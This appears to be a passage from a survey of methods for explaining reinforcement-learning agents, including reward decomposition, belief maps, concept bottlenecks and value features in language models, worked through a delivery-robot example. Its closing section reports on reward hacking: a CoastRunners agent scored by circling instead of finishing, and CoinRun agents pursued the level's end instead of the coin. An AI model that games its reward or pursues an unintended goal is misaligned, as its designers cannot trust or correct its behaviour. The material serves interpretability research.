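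A bottleneck makes causal tests simple. The analyst can set "floor wet" to "no" and see what the robot does, without first finding the right activations. But this tests only the second half of the agent. The first half might set "floor wet" to "yes" because the lobby lights are on. The robot would then be responding to the lights, and the explanation "because the floor was wet" would be wrong. Testing for this requires a wet floor with the lights off.

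An agent with a bottleneck can't respond to anything missing from its list of concepts. Suppose the hospital puts up its warning sign, but the only concept on the robot's list is "floor wet". On a dry day with the sign up, the long corridor is better by 3 points. The robot can't tell that day from a dry day without the sign, so if signs are rare it will take the short corridor and lose 3 points each time. In a game as complicated as chess, nobody could be sure of having listed everything that matters.

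Training pushes the agent to recover those points, and it may do so by passing extra information through the listed concepts. Many bottlenecks pass on a concept as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The robot's network could learn to output 0.1 for a dry floor without the sign and 0.3 for a dry floor with it, and to take the long corridor at anything above 0.2. Both values look like "dry" to a person reading the list, but the difference between them carries information about the sign, which researchers call leakage. The explanation would be that the robot thought the floor was dry and took the long corridor anyway, which is baffling because the real reason isn't on the list.

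Rounding every concept to exactly 0 or 1 stops this particular trick, and the robot goes back to losing 3 points. Adding "sign up" to the list solves the problem properly, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing. If the robot's action changes when a concept moves from 0.1 to 0.3, even though the concept's listed meaning stays the same, something may be leaking.

### Letting the system find its own concepts

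Much recent work aims to avoid the hand-written list. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses which concepts to include. In the delivery example, the colour of the corridor walls is a valid concept, but it can be left out because the best route never depends on it. Leaving out the sign would lead to worse routes, because two days that differ only in the sign need different ones.

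*Prism* (2026) describes a method that needs no list at all. It first trains an ordinary agent and freezes the part of the network that processes the observation. For Go on a 7 × 7 board, this part turns each position into 128 numbers. A clustering algorithm then sorts the positions from many games into a fixed number of groups with similar numbers. Finally, the method trains a new policy whose only input is the label of the group that the current position is closest to:

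concept = the k for which the distance between f(observation) and centre k is smallest

The label is the policy's only input, so no other information about the position can reach the policy, and if changing the label changes its behaviour, the difference must come from the concept. The method can't guarantee that the concept means anything to people. "The agent played there because the position belongs to group 17" is a true causal explanation, but it helps nobody until a person has looked through the positions in group 17 and found what they have in common. They may have nothing in common that people have a word for. The policy also has to treat all the positions in a group alike, so having few groups limits how well it can play, while having many leaves more of them to interpret.

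*Escaping Local Views* (2026) studies several agents acting together and represents their concepts as lists of numbers learned during training. Without a constraint, these numbers can become an arbitrary code. The method therefore also trains them to predict what each agent observes, and trains another network to predict an agent's next concepts from its current concepts and action. The agents earn an extra reward when the predicted concepts are inaccurate, which encourages them to explore unfamiliar situations.

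Tying concepts to the observation in this way keeps them informative, but even a highly informative number can have no name, or can describe a part of the scene that doesn't influence the action. Zhang and colleagues used only concepts chosen by experts because they thought people still have to do a good deal of grouping, pruning and matching before automatically discovered concepts are usable. Someone who does that work by looking at examples is guessing what a concept means, and can test the guess as with the cheese channels. If group 17 stands for "a stone is about to be captured", adding a stone that removes the threat should move the position out of the group, and an equally large change elsewhere on the board usually should not.

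## Splitting Q-values by type of reward

We can know that the delivery robot has learned the concept "floor wet" without knowing why it takes the long way when the floor is wet. Water might break parcels, or it might slow the wheels. We can't tell which from the robot's Q-values, 6 for the long corridor and 2 for the short one, because each combines time, delivery and breakage in one total.

Reward decomposition keeps these parts separate. The designer writes the reward as a sum of named components, and the agent learns one Q-function for each. Earlier researchers had split rewards to speed up learning, but *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) did it to explain decisions. Many rewards are already sums, though learning algorithms usually receive only the total. For example, the reward for OpenAI's agents in the video game Dota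 2 added up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth.

For the robot at the junction, the parts are:

| Component | Long | Short | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Delivery | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Breakage | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | +4 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last column a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. (The study of 124 people mentioned earlier, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), tested reward-decomposition bars on non-experts.)

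### Learning the parts for the right agent

A Q-value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the components have to agree about that. The method first finds the next action with the largest total and then uses it to update every component:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the largest sum of Q_c(s′, a′) over all components c

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ × Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Adding up these updates over all components gives the ordinary Q-learning update, so with a table of values, the split doesn't change what the agent learns to do.

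An earlier method, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), updates each component with the action that is best for that component alone. To see what goes wrong, suppose the robot starts one step before the junction, next to a lift that delivers the parcel intact in 4 steps. Walking through the junction and down the long corridor takes 5 steps.

| First move | Time | Delivery | Breakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
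| Lift | −4 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Walk, correct values | −5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Walk, HRA values | −3 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

HRA's time value comes from the short corridor, and its other two values come from the long one. No trip is both that fast and that safe. The HRA robot would walk, because 7 is more than 6, but it would then take the long corridor and end up with 5. The explanation would be that walking saves a step, although it actually adds one.

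Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this happen in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. When the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure, it pushed against a wall until the episode ended. It calculated its treasure values as if it would fetch the treasure next, and its gold values as if it would fetch the gold. Stepping onto the treasure ends the episode, so every other move appeared to lead to extra gold.

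They also tried updating the components with the action the agent actually takes next, even when it is chosen at random for exploration. A robot that enters the wet corridor on 5% of its training trips would then learn a breakage value of −0.2 for walking to the junction. Once its engineers switched exploration off, it would never enter the corridor, but its explanations would still include the risk of breakage.

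Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, in the method with a shared best action, every component converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof assumes that the agent keeps its values in a table, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and reduces its learning rate in the standard way. Early in training, the components' targets shift because the best next action keeps changing, but they settle after a finite number of updates. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the network version's errors fell nearly to zero in Cliffworld, where the researchers could calculate the true values.

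### The smallest sufficient set of reasons

With ten components, a full list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues defined a minimal sufficient explanation. Let Δ_c be the chosen action's Q-value for component c minus the foil's. Then:

- d is the total size of all the negative differences, i.e. the chosen action's disadvantage.
- MSX⁺ is the smallest set of positive differences that add up to more than d. If several sets are equally small, the one with the largest sum wins.
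- v is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member.
- MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is more than v.

For the robot, the disadvantage is d = 2. Delivery contributes 2, which doesn't exceed d. Breakage contributes 4, which is enough by itself, so MSX⁺ contains only breakage. Removing breakage leaves v = 0, which the time difference exceeds, so MSX⁻ contains time. The explanation is that the robot took the long corridor to avoid breakage, although that route takes longer.

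The negative set shows why all the positive reasons are needed. If the risk of breakage were only 8%, the differences would be −2 for time, +0.8 for delivery and +1.6 for breakage. Breakage alone would no longer outweigh the extra time, so the explanation would have to include delivery too.

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) presents an earlier version of this idea for agents that plan with a known model. It writes the value of an action as a sum of terms, each a reward multiplied by how often the agent expects to receive it. Its explanation cites the fewest terms needed to prove that the action is best, even if every omitted term takes its worst possible value.

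This is a stricter standard. Suppose we treat delivery and breakage as single outcomes of each trip. An explanation of the long route that cited only the delivery would have to allow for the breakage penalty of 20. That would give 10 − 4 − 20 = −14, which is less than the short route's 2, so the explanation would also have to cite the absence of breakage. Even so, the explanations were often short. In a system that advised students on courses, 134 of 182 explanations needed one term and the rest needed two. In a system that helped people with dementia wash their hands, explanations needed between two and six terms out of a possible 19.

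Juozapaitis and colleagues applied their own version to Lunar Lander and split its reward into eight components. Some of these were shaping rewards, extra points that designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, the explanation for firing the main engine consisted mainly of shaping rewards for speed and distance, and the crash penalty hardly contributed. They concluded that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the policy.

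### Whether the components are the agent's reasons

If an agent chooses an action by adding up its component Q-values, those components are part of the decision. If an engineer changed the long corridor's time value from −4 to −9, its total would fall to 1 and the robot would take the short corridor. But removing a sufficient reason does not always change the decision. Without the breakage values, the two corridors would tie at 6, and the robot would still take the long one, but only because its rule breaks ties in favour of the long corridor.

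The components are also the designer's categories. In a precursor of this method, Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, had programmers name the reward types by annotating their code. Different programmers could divide the same reward differently, especially when two components depend on the same event. An intact parcel earns the robot 10 points and a broken one costs it 20, apart from the time, and there are several ways to write that down:

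| How the designer writes the reward | Time | Delivery | Breakage | Reason for the long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 if intact, −20 if broken | −2 | +2 | +4 | To avoid breakage |
| +10 on arrival in any condition, −30 if broken | −2 | 0 | +6 | To avoid breakage |
| +30 if intact, −20 on every trip | −2 | +6 | 0 | To deliver the parcel |

All three robots get the same return on every trip and take the same routes. Neither reason is wrong, since breaking a parcel and failing to deliver it are the same event here. But the choice between them depends on how the designer divided the reward into types, and nothing in the robot's behaviour could determine it.

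A correct decomposition can also hide a cause. At the lift, the robot with correct values prefers riding to walking by 1 point for time, with no difference in delivery or breakage, so the explanation is "because it's faster". But the lift is faster only because the robot would take a detour around the wet corridor if it walked. If the floor were dry, walking would take 3 steps and be worth 7, so the robot would walk. The wet floor is therefore a but-for cause of the choice, but the breakage difference is zero because the robot avoids the wet corridor either way, and the detour's extra steps are counted under time.

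This makes the Lunar Lander result less clear than it looks. A small crash component may only mean that the agent would land safely after either action, because it could correct for a missed engine burn a moment later. The researchers would have had to retrain the agent without the crash penalty to find out how much the penalty shaped the policy.

Finally, the learned values can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the HRA agent had large positive Q-values for components that can only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights. It produced small positive values early in training, and the updates then amplified them because each estimate feeds into the next. Someone looking only at total Q-values would probably have missed the error. Other errors are harder to spot. If a time value is 3 too high and a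 breakage value is 3 too low, the total and the signs still look normal.

### The part of the state behind each component

A breakage value of −4 does not reveal what in the camera image it depends on. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mask for each reward component, which keeps some of the information about the state and blocks the rest. For the robot, the breakage mask should keep the water and drop the lobby lights. The masks have to meet three requirements, each with its own loss (a quantity that training tries to make small):

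- **Sufficiency.** The masked states must contain enough information to predict the reward. The loss is the distance between the actual reward and the sum of the predictions from the masked states.
- **Sparseness.** A masked state should contain as little else as possible. Training maximises the uncertainty about the full state that remains for someone who knows only the masked one. In practice, the loss penalises large masks.
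- **Orthogonality.** The masked states for different components should share little information, so the loss is the mutual information between each pair.

Another loss applies to features that the designers already know are irrelevant, such as the score on a game screen. It penalizes any change in the network's internal description of the state when these features are altered.

Only this last loss involves an intervention. The other three measure how much information one thing carries about another. If the lobby lights were on whenever the floor was wet, a mask that kept the lights and removed the water could therefore satisfy all three.

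Lu and colleagues tested two versions. In R-Mask, the masks are trained to predict reward using only the total as the target, while the agent still acts on the full state. In Q-Mask, the agent receives the component rewards separately, and each Q-function sees only its masked state. Q-Mask gives better evidence of what the agent uses, because information that the masks block cannot reach its Q-values.

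In the Atari game Gopher, the player earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. R-Mask produced masks that picked out the gopher and the player, and the researchers judged them more distinct than Q-Mask's. When they gave the agent the masked states instead of the full one, it chose the same action 84.6% of the time. In Ms. Pac-Man, it did so only 65.8% of the time, so the masks left out information that affected about a third of its decisions. Without the losses for sparseness and orthogonality, the figure was 88.2%. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man also depend on each other, since eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible, and Lu and colleagues report that this made the rewards harder to predict.

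Only one task, a small grid with a monster and a treasure, had a known correct answer. One mask should hide the monster's coordinates and the other the treasure's. Q-Mask averaged 0.51 and R-Mask 1.91 on a score where anything below 1 counts as effective. R-Mask therefore failed this test, although its Atari pictures were more convincing than Q-Mask's.

The grid also shows how a learned division can go wrong. For two of the four moves in one state, R-Mask predicted a total reward of about 0.02, but this was the sum of roughly 0.3 for one component and roughly −0.3 for the other. Training on the total can't correct this because the errors cancel. Lu and colleagues warn of an extreme case in which the whole reward is assigned to one component and none to the others. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes another learned division that also needed an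 extra loss to keep the parts distinct.

### Separate predictors for sources of reward

Many agents have no Q-values to split. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, leave the agent as it is and train additional models alongside it. Each of these influence predictors learns from one source of reward and ignores its sign:

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × max over a′ of U_c(s′, a′)

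When a user asks why the agent didn't do something else, the system simulates both courses of action and compares the average influences along them. It puts the result into a sentence template, such as "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer". The word "fear" comes from the template, and the agent need not have anything like fear.

The formula chooses the best next action separately for each source, as HRA does, and treats penalties as something to seek out. It therefore measures how strongly the agent could encounter a source of reward, whatever it plans to do. At the lift, the breakage predictor would give walking a value of 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it would reflect the wet corridor, which the correct breakage component did not. But it would give the same value if the long corridor took only 2 steps. Walking would then be worth 7 and the lift 6 whether the short corridor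 was wet or dry, so the water would not affect the choice between them.

In a simple grid world, Alabdulkarim and colleagues predicted the agent's action by adding the positive influences and subtracting the negative ones. They were right 72% of the time, and 83% of the time in states where at least one influence was strong. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, they trained 15 predictors. The predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3% on average over nine runs. This is a close match, but the comparison tests only the total, not how the predictors divide it.

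They also ran a study with 81 people, who watched an agent go to a green square past coloured shapes, some of them dangerous. Participants had to predict whether it would go up or down. The researchers decided which shape was dangerous only after the first prediction, so that everyone started out wrong. The next two predictions counted:

| Explanation | People who got both right |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 18 of 21 |
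| Average Q-values of the two paths | 14 of 21 |
| Map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. Participants also found the experiential explanations easier to understand than the Q-values or the map. However, only the experiential explanations named the dangerous shape. Telling people "the blue squares are dangerous" might have worked just as well without any influence predictors, so the study is better evidence for naming the source of a reward than for using these predictors to find it.

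### Dividing the reward with a language model

Some researchers have used language models to make decompositions easier to use. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a system in which a language model answers users' questions from the output of a decomposition. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a language model to propose the decomposition itself. The model reads the code that computes the reward, identifies the meaningful parts and rewrites the code to return them separately. Other language models check the result and help fix errors.

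Their test case was an agent that controls two pumps to keep the water in two tanks at set levels. When asked about a decision, the system runs the trained policy forward in a simulator and adds up each reward component. The simulation also shows when each component should arrive. In one example, the agent first reduced the error in the second tank and later reduced both errors together. Because the simulator follows the agent's actual policy, this method avoids HRA's mistake, and it requires no retraining. But the agent is a soft actor-critic, so the components describe the likely results of its action, and its policy network may never have compared them.

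Kim and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 matched about 97% of 90 test questions to the right explanation tool. They also measured how often the system succeeded in writing alternative policies for comparison. Neither test covers dividing the reward into components. That was easy here because the formula was already a sum of three terms, one for each tank's error and one for abrupt changes to the pumps. With the delivery robot's code, the model would have to decide whether to count a broken parcel as a breakage, a failed delivery or both. An engineer can check that the proposed components add up to the original reward on every recorded trip, but all three ways of writing the robot's reward would pass that check.

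## Reading Q-values as predictions of what will happen

Splitting a Q-value by type of reward shows how much each type contributes, but many users would rather know what the agent expects to happen. A Q-value is an average over possible futures, so we might hope to recover those futures from it. These futures would be useful for causal explanation because, as Dazeley and colleagues point out, each state in a sequence depends on the action taken in the state before it.

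We saw this difficulty with the delivery robot, where a Q-value of 2 fits both the wet short corridor and a dry detour of 8 steps.

### Why the futures can't be recovered afterwards

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) state this difficulty as a theorem. They define an agent's intended outcome as the future states that contributed to its Q-values. They claim that nobody can recover it from an ordinary trained agent if the problem has more than one optimal policy.

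The proof is a counterexample. From the starting state, the actions "up" and "down" bring no reward, and each leads to a second choice between an action that earns 2 and one that earns 1. There is no discounting, so "up" and "down" both have a Q-value of 2, and the starting state also has a value of 2. One best policy goes up and the other goes down, and they end in different places, so someone who knows only the value of 2 can't tell which of the two futures it refers to.

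This argument holds for a single Q-value, but Yau and colleagues conclude that no method applied after training could work. An analyst with the whole table of Q-values and a simulator could choose the action with the largest Q-value in each state and see where the agent goes. Yau and colleagues object that such simulations show how the agent behaves when tested, while its Q-values reflect what it experienced in training.

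A different example supports them better. A second robot could be trained in a building where parcels never break, but thieves take 60% of those carried through the short corridor on wet days. The robot receives no reward or penalty for a stolen parcel. The Q-value of the short corridor is then −2 + 0.4 × 10 = 2, and every other entry in the table also matches the first robot's. Nobody could tell from the two tables which robot had learned about breakages and which about theft. A simulation would show only what happens in the simulated building.

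### Recording the expected events during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to keep the information that the Q-value discards. While the agent learns its Q-values, it also learns a "belief map" H, which holds the expected number of future visits to every combination of state and action:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γ × H(s′, a⁺) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the largest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the Q-learning update with a visit in place of the reward. If we group the robot's visits by type of event, its maps contain:

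| Route | Steps | Deliveries | Breakages | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, wet | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Dry detour | 8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying the counts, H, by the rewards and adding the results gives the Q-value, e.g. 2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 2. Yau and colleagues proved that this holds after every update, even early in training when the Q-values are still wrong. H and Q both start at zero, so they agree. Each update moves both by the same fraction towards their targets, and H's target multiplied by the rewards is Q's target.

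The proof requires that H and Q are tables that start at zero, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The delivery robot example violates the last condition, because the same step on the wet floor can give a reward of 9 or −21. Adding "delivered" and "broken" as separate states with their own rewards solves this. Yau and colleagues did the same for blackjack, adding states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

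The products −2, 8 and −4 are the values that reward decomposition gives the robot for time, delivery and breakage. The map also shows which places the robot expects to pass through. In the earlier example, the robot preferred the lift to walking "because it's faster". The map for walking would show the detour through the long corridor, but not that a wet floor caused it.

Yau and colleagues used the maps to diagnose a bad blackjack player. They trained one agent properly and another on a small, fixed set of past games. The poorly trained agent stopped taking cards too early because, as its map showed, it put too much weight on going bust. In a simulated taxi task, the map at first showed several overlapping routes, which narrowed to the shortest one as the taxi drove.

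They also present one taxi decision as a choice between two equally good plans, but the Q-values were 7.71 and 7.08, so the agent did not rate the plans equally. Perhaps it had not finished learning the value of the second-best action, which it would have tried less often.

The guarantee fails for neural networks because their weights start at random values. A second network has to learn the map, and Yau and colleagues warn that it could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. Even an accurate map is only a record, so the robot would take the same routes if an engineer deleted it.

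### Translating values into a chance of success

A nurse who only wants to know whether the parcel will arrive doesn't need a full map. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) reduced the prediction to one number, the probability that the agent completes its task after a given action, and estimated it in three ways.

The memory-based method stores every episode and divides the number of times an action was part of a successful episode by the number of times the agent took it. This is easy to understand, but it needs more and more memory, and the count includes failures from early training that the agent would no longer repeat.

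The learning-based method keeps a second table alongside the Q-values:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

The flag φ is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a′ is the action it takes next. For the short corridor, P settles around 0.8. This value is the "deliveries" entry of the belief map, learned without the map's other entries.

The introspection-based method needs no extra memory, because it calculates the probability from the Q-value itself. It assumes that a Q-value is roughly the final reward R, discounted once for each of the n steps still to go. From Q ≈ R × γⁿ, we can work out n. Cruz and colleagues then rescaled n to obtain a probability:

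P ≈ (1 − σ) × [ ½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1 ]

They cut off results below 0 or above 1. The analyst has to supply σ, the chance that an action does not lead where it should. But the estimate also depends on how many steps away success is, so with γ = 0.9 and σ = 0, an agent that is certain to succeed in 10 steps gets an estimated probability of 77% instead of 100%.

The delivery robot's step costs make things worse. With R = 10 and σ = 0, since the robot always moves where it intends, the formula gives:

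| Route | Q-value | Estimated chance of delivery | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, wet | 2 | 65% | 80% |
| Dry detour | 2 | 65% | 100% |
| Long corridor | 6 | 89% | 100% |

No formula could be correct for both of the first two rows, because its input, the Q-value, is the same in each. The formula is undefined for negative Q-values, since negative numbers have no logarithm.

Cruz and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula worked well in a simulated building with six rooms, where a robot had to reach a table without leaving through the wrong door. Across 20 agents, its mean squared error against the memory-based estimates was below 0.01 for every action from the starting room, compared with 0.011 to 0.018 for the learning-based method. However, the table was only three moves from the start, so distance could barely lower the estimate. Cruz and colleagues had also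 scaled the formula to make its curve resemble those of the other two methods, so the agreement is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

They then used the formula for a robot arm that sorts six objects. According to the resulting explanation, grabbing an object gave a 59% chance of sorting everything, compared with 38% for moving left. They did not compare these figures with how often the arm succeeded. The reward also included points for each sorted object and a small penalty for slowness, so a Q-value could change even if the chance of success did not.

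A probability can be correct and still not explain an agent's choice. The delivery robot retrained with a penalty of 4 points per step chooses an 80% chance of delivery over guaranteed delivery only because the riskier option saves time.

### Making the decision depend on the predictions

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, designed an agent that has to use its predictions. The designers name some features, such as steps, deliveries and breakages. One network predicts how much of each feature will accumulate if the agent takes an action and then follows its own policy. A second network, the combining function C, sees only these predictions and turns them into a Q-value:

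Q(s, a) = C(predicted features after taking a in s)

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are the reward components and C adds them up. The general version can use features that carry no reward, and C can be any function the network can learn.

In a concept bottleneck, pressure to earn more reward can make the listed concepts carry hidden information. Lin and colleagues' training removes this pressure because the prediction network learns only from what actually accumulates, and the Q-value error adjusts only the combining function.

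If C multiplies the three features by −1, 10 and −20, the explanation of the long route is the same as in reward decomposition, with contributions of −2, +2 and +4 to the gap of 4. If C is curved, its slope changes between the foil's predictions and the chosen action's, so the method uses the average slope along a straight line between the two. This technique is called integrated gradients.

Lin and colleagues call an explanation sound if the weights multiplied by the differences add up exactly to the gap in Q-values, which is an easy condition to meet. For example, a weight of +2 on the long corridor's 2 extra steps and 0 on everything else would also give the gap of 4, and the explanation would be that the robot prefers that corridor because it has more steps. The way the method calculates the weights rules this out.

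They proved that a table version learns the best policy, and that its predictions come as close to correct as we like if the algorithm waits long enough between updates of its targets. The proof assumes the usual conditions for Q-learning and features rich enough that two actions with the same predictions never need different Q-values. If the features left out breakages, for example, a broken parcel and a stolen one would look the same, although the agent loses 20 points for the broken one. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

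Requiring the agents to predict didn't hurt their performance. In Lunar Lander and in Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, they ended up performing as well as standard agents over 10 training runs. In Tug of War, a two-lane strategy game built in StarCraft 2, the agent with 17 features won nearly every game.

Explanations of mistakes were the most useful. In Cart Pole, an agent near the right end of the track correctly pushed left, and the explanation cited the cart's position. In the mirror-image situation, near the left end, it pushed left again, towards the edge. This time the explanation cited the pole's angle, so the agent had apparently not learned how dangerous the left edge was.

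In Tug of War, an agent lost its bottom base to an opponent it had not trained against. It had the money to defend the base but spent almost none of it. The explanation showed that the agent predicted it would do more damage in the top lane later. Lin and colleagues think the agent had never lost to such an attack in training, and suggest training it against more varied opponents. They didn't report retraining either agent to check these diagnoses.

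### When the rewards arrive

Two actions can also differ in when they pay off. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, describe a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Their agent predicts a separate reward for each step:

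| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Both routes are worth 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins come sooner.

In general, the agent predicts each of the next N rewards and combines all later rewards into one final number. These numbers add up to the Q-value, but they can't be recovered from it. The agent learns each prediction by comparing it with the next state's prediction for one fewer step ahead, because a reward two steps away will be one step away after the next move. When the researchers trained only the total, the separate predictions were inaccurate.

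For the delivery robot, the expected rewards would be −1 then 3 for the short corridor, and −1 seven times then 9 for the detour. This separates the two routes but doesn't show the risk, because the 3 is still a weighted average of 9 and −21. Towers and colleagues can read an expected reward as a probability only where each reward is either zero or one fixed amount.

Trained Atari agents were retrained for 5 million steps. The new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games with reported scores, and training ran about 10% slower. In Space Invaders, an agent expected a reward every 8 or 9 steps, in time with its shots. In Seaquest, firing at once brought a reward sooner, but waiting made no lasting difference. The retrained agent is a different agent and may have other reasons for the same action, so its explanations may not apply to an agent already in use.

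### Agents without Q-values

All these methods start from an agent that estimates values, but many language models learn from rewards without a value network. In GRPO, for example, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the average of their rewards serves as the baseline. Such a model has no value output to divide up, though it might still compute something like a value internally.

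The best evidence that a language model can do this comes from a model that learned to predict text, not to earn rewards. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024), Llama 3 70B played a small game described in its prompt. In each round, it chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. It played 100 games of 30 rounds each, and improved with the results in its prompt while its weights stayed fixed. The 8B version of Llama did no better than chance.

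A Q-learning model fitted the 70B model's choices better than one that considered only immediate rewards. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features, to look for the temporal difference error inside the network. This error is the quantity in square brackets in the Q-learning update, and it measures how much better or worse a step turned out than expected. One feature in the 34th of 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, and others tracked the Q-values.

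Any search through so many features will find some correlation, so the interventions are better evidence than the correlation itself. Setting the error feature to zero before each choice made the model earn fewer points and behave less like a Q-learner. Setting it to −10 also weakened the match between later activity and the Q-values. Switching off the feature least correlated with the error did not make the model's choices less like Q-learning.

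In a second task, the model read about agents moving through a 5 × 5 grid and predicted their next moves. Switching off four error features made its predictions clearly worse, while switching off control features had little effect. A third task had no rewards, only a sequence of words generated by walking around a hidden network. Switching off one feature cut the model's accuracy from 24.3%, close to the best possible 25%, to 18.9%.

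This is good evidence that the model uses these features, but weaker evidence that they represent what their label suggests, because the control features may have been doing very little. A stricter control would be a feature that is just as active but unrelated to the error. Demircan and colleagues also didn't test whether raising the value of "left" would make the model go left, although the researchers in the maze study did run this kind of test with the cheese. The values belonged to a game in the prompt, so the results don't show that a language model has learned the value of its actions under its own training reward.

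*Represented but Not Used* (2026) runs the missing test on language-model agents in a grid task and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It compares two ways of editing a value to change the agent's action. The first moves the network's activity in the direction a probe uses to read the value. The second, Natural Value Transport, learns how the activity normally changes when the values of the available actions differ, and applies that change. The controls are edits of the same size in random or shuffled directions.

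A failed probe edit alone would not show that the agent ignores the value, because probes can pick up activity that has no effect on the action. But if neither edit works better than a random one, the network may contain a value that does not affect the agent's choices, and citing that value would not explain them.

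## Inferring an agent's goal

An agent's action usually has several predictable results, and the agent may be acting to achieve only one of them. When the delivery robot takes the long corridor, the parcel arrives intact, but the robot also wears down its wheels and passes the reception desk. If we say that the robot went that way to protect the parcel, we pick one of these results as its goal, and we need evidence for that.

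### Reward, designer and behaviour

"Goal" can mean the reward used in training, what the designer wanted, or what the trained agent pursues. The reward can fail to express what the designer wanted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which an agent found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles without finishing the course. Even when the reward is good, the trained agent can end up pursuing something else.

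Suppose two versions of the delivery robot see the floor through a camera, and every shiny floor in their training was also wet. One learns to avoid floors that break parcels, and the other learns to avoid shiny floors. They take the same route on every trip until a cleaner polishes the short corridor and leaves it dry. The first robot then takes the short corridor and earns 8, while the second goes the long way and earns 6. More training in the old building would not have helped the second robot, because it was already earning the maximum reward there.

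### The coin at the end of the level

Something similar happened in CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

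Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralization for an agent that keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. To distinguish this from an agent that just gets stuck, they compare how probable the agent's path is under policies that seek some goal and under policies that seek none. In a small grid, the probability of goal-seeking was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with a prior probability for each, and it soon becomes infeasible in larger environments.

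Moving the coin showed that the agents were not pursuing it, but their behavior was consistent with both "move right" and "go to the wall". To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

Across 950 images, however, the critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the estimates peaked just before the agent reached the wall. Someone who used the critic to explain the agent's behavior would say that the agent was heading for the wall, and would wrongly expect it to stop there.

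"Move right" may not fully describe the agent's goal either. An agent that sought coins but recognised them only beside a wall would also ignore a coin in the open, and it might keep searching to the right if it found none at the wall. Langosco and colleagues claim only that a plausible wrong goal explains the behaviour.

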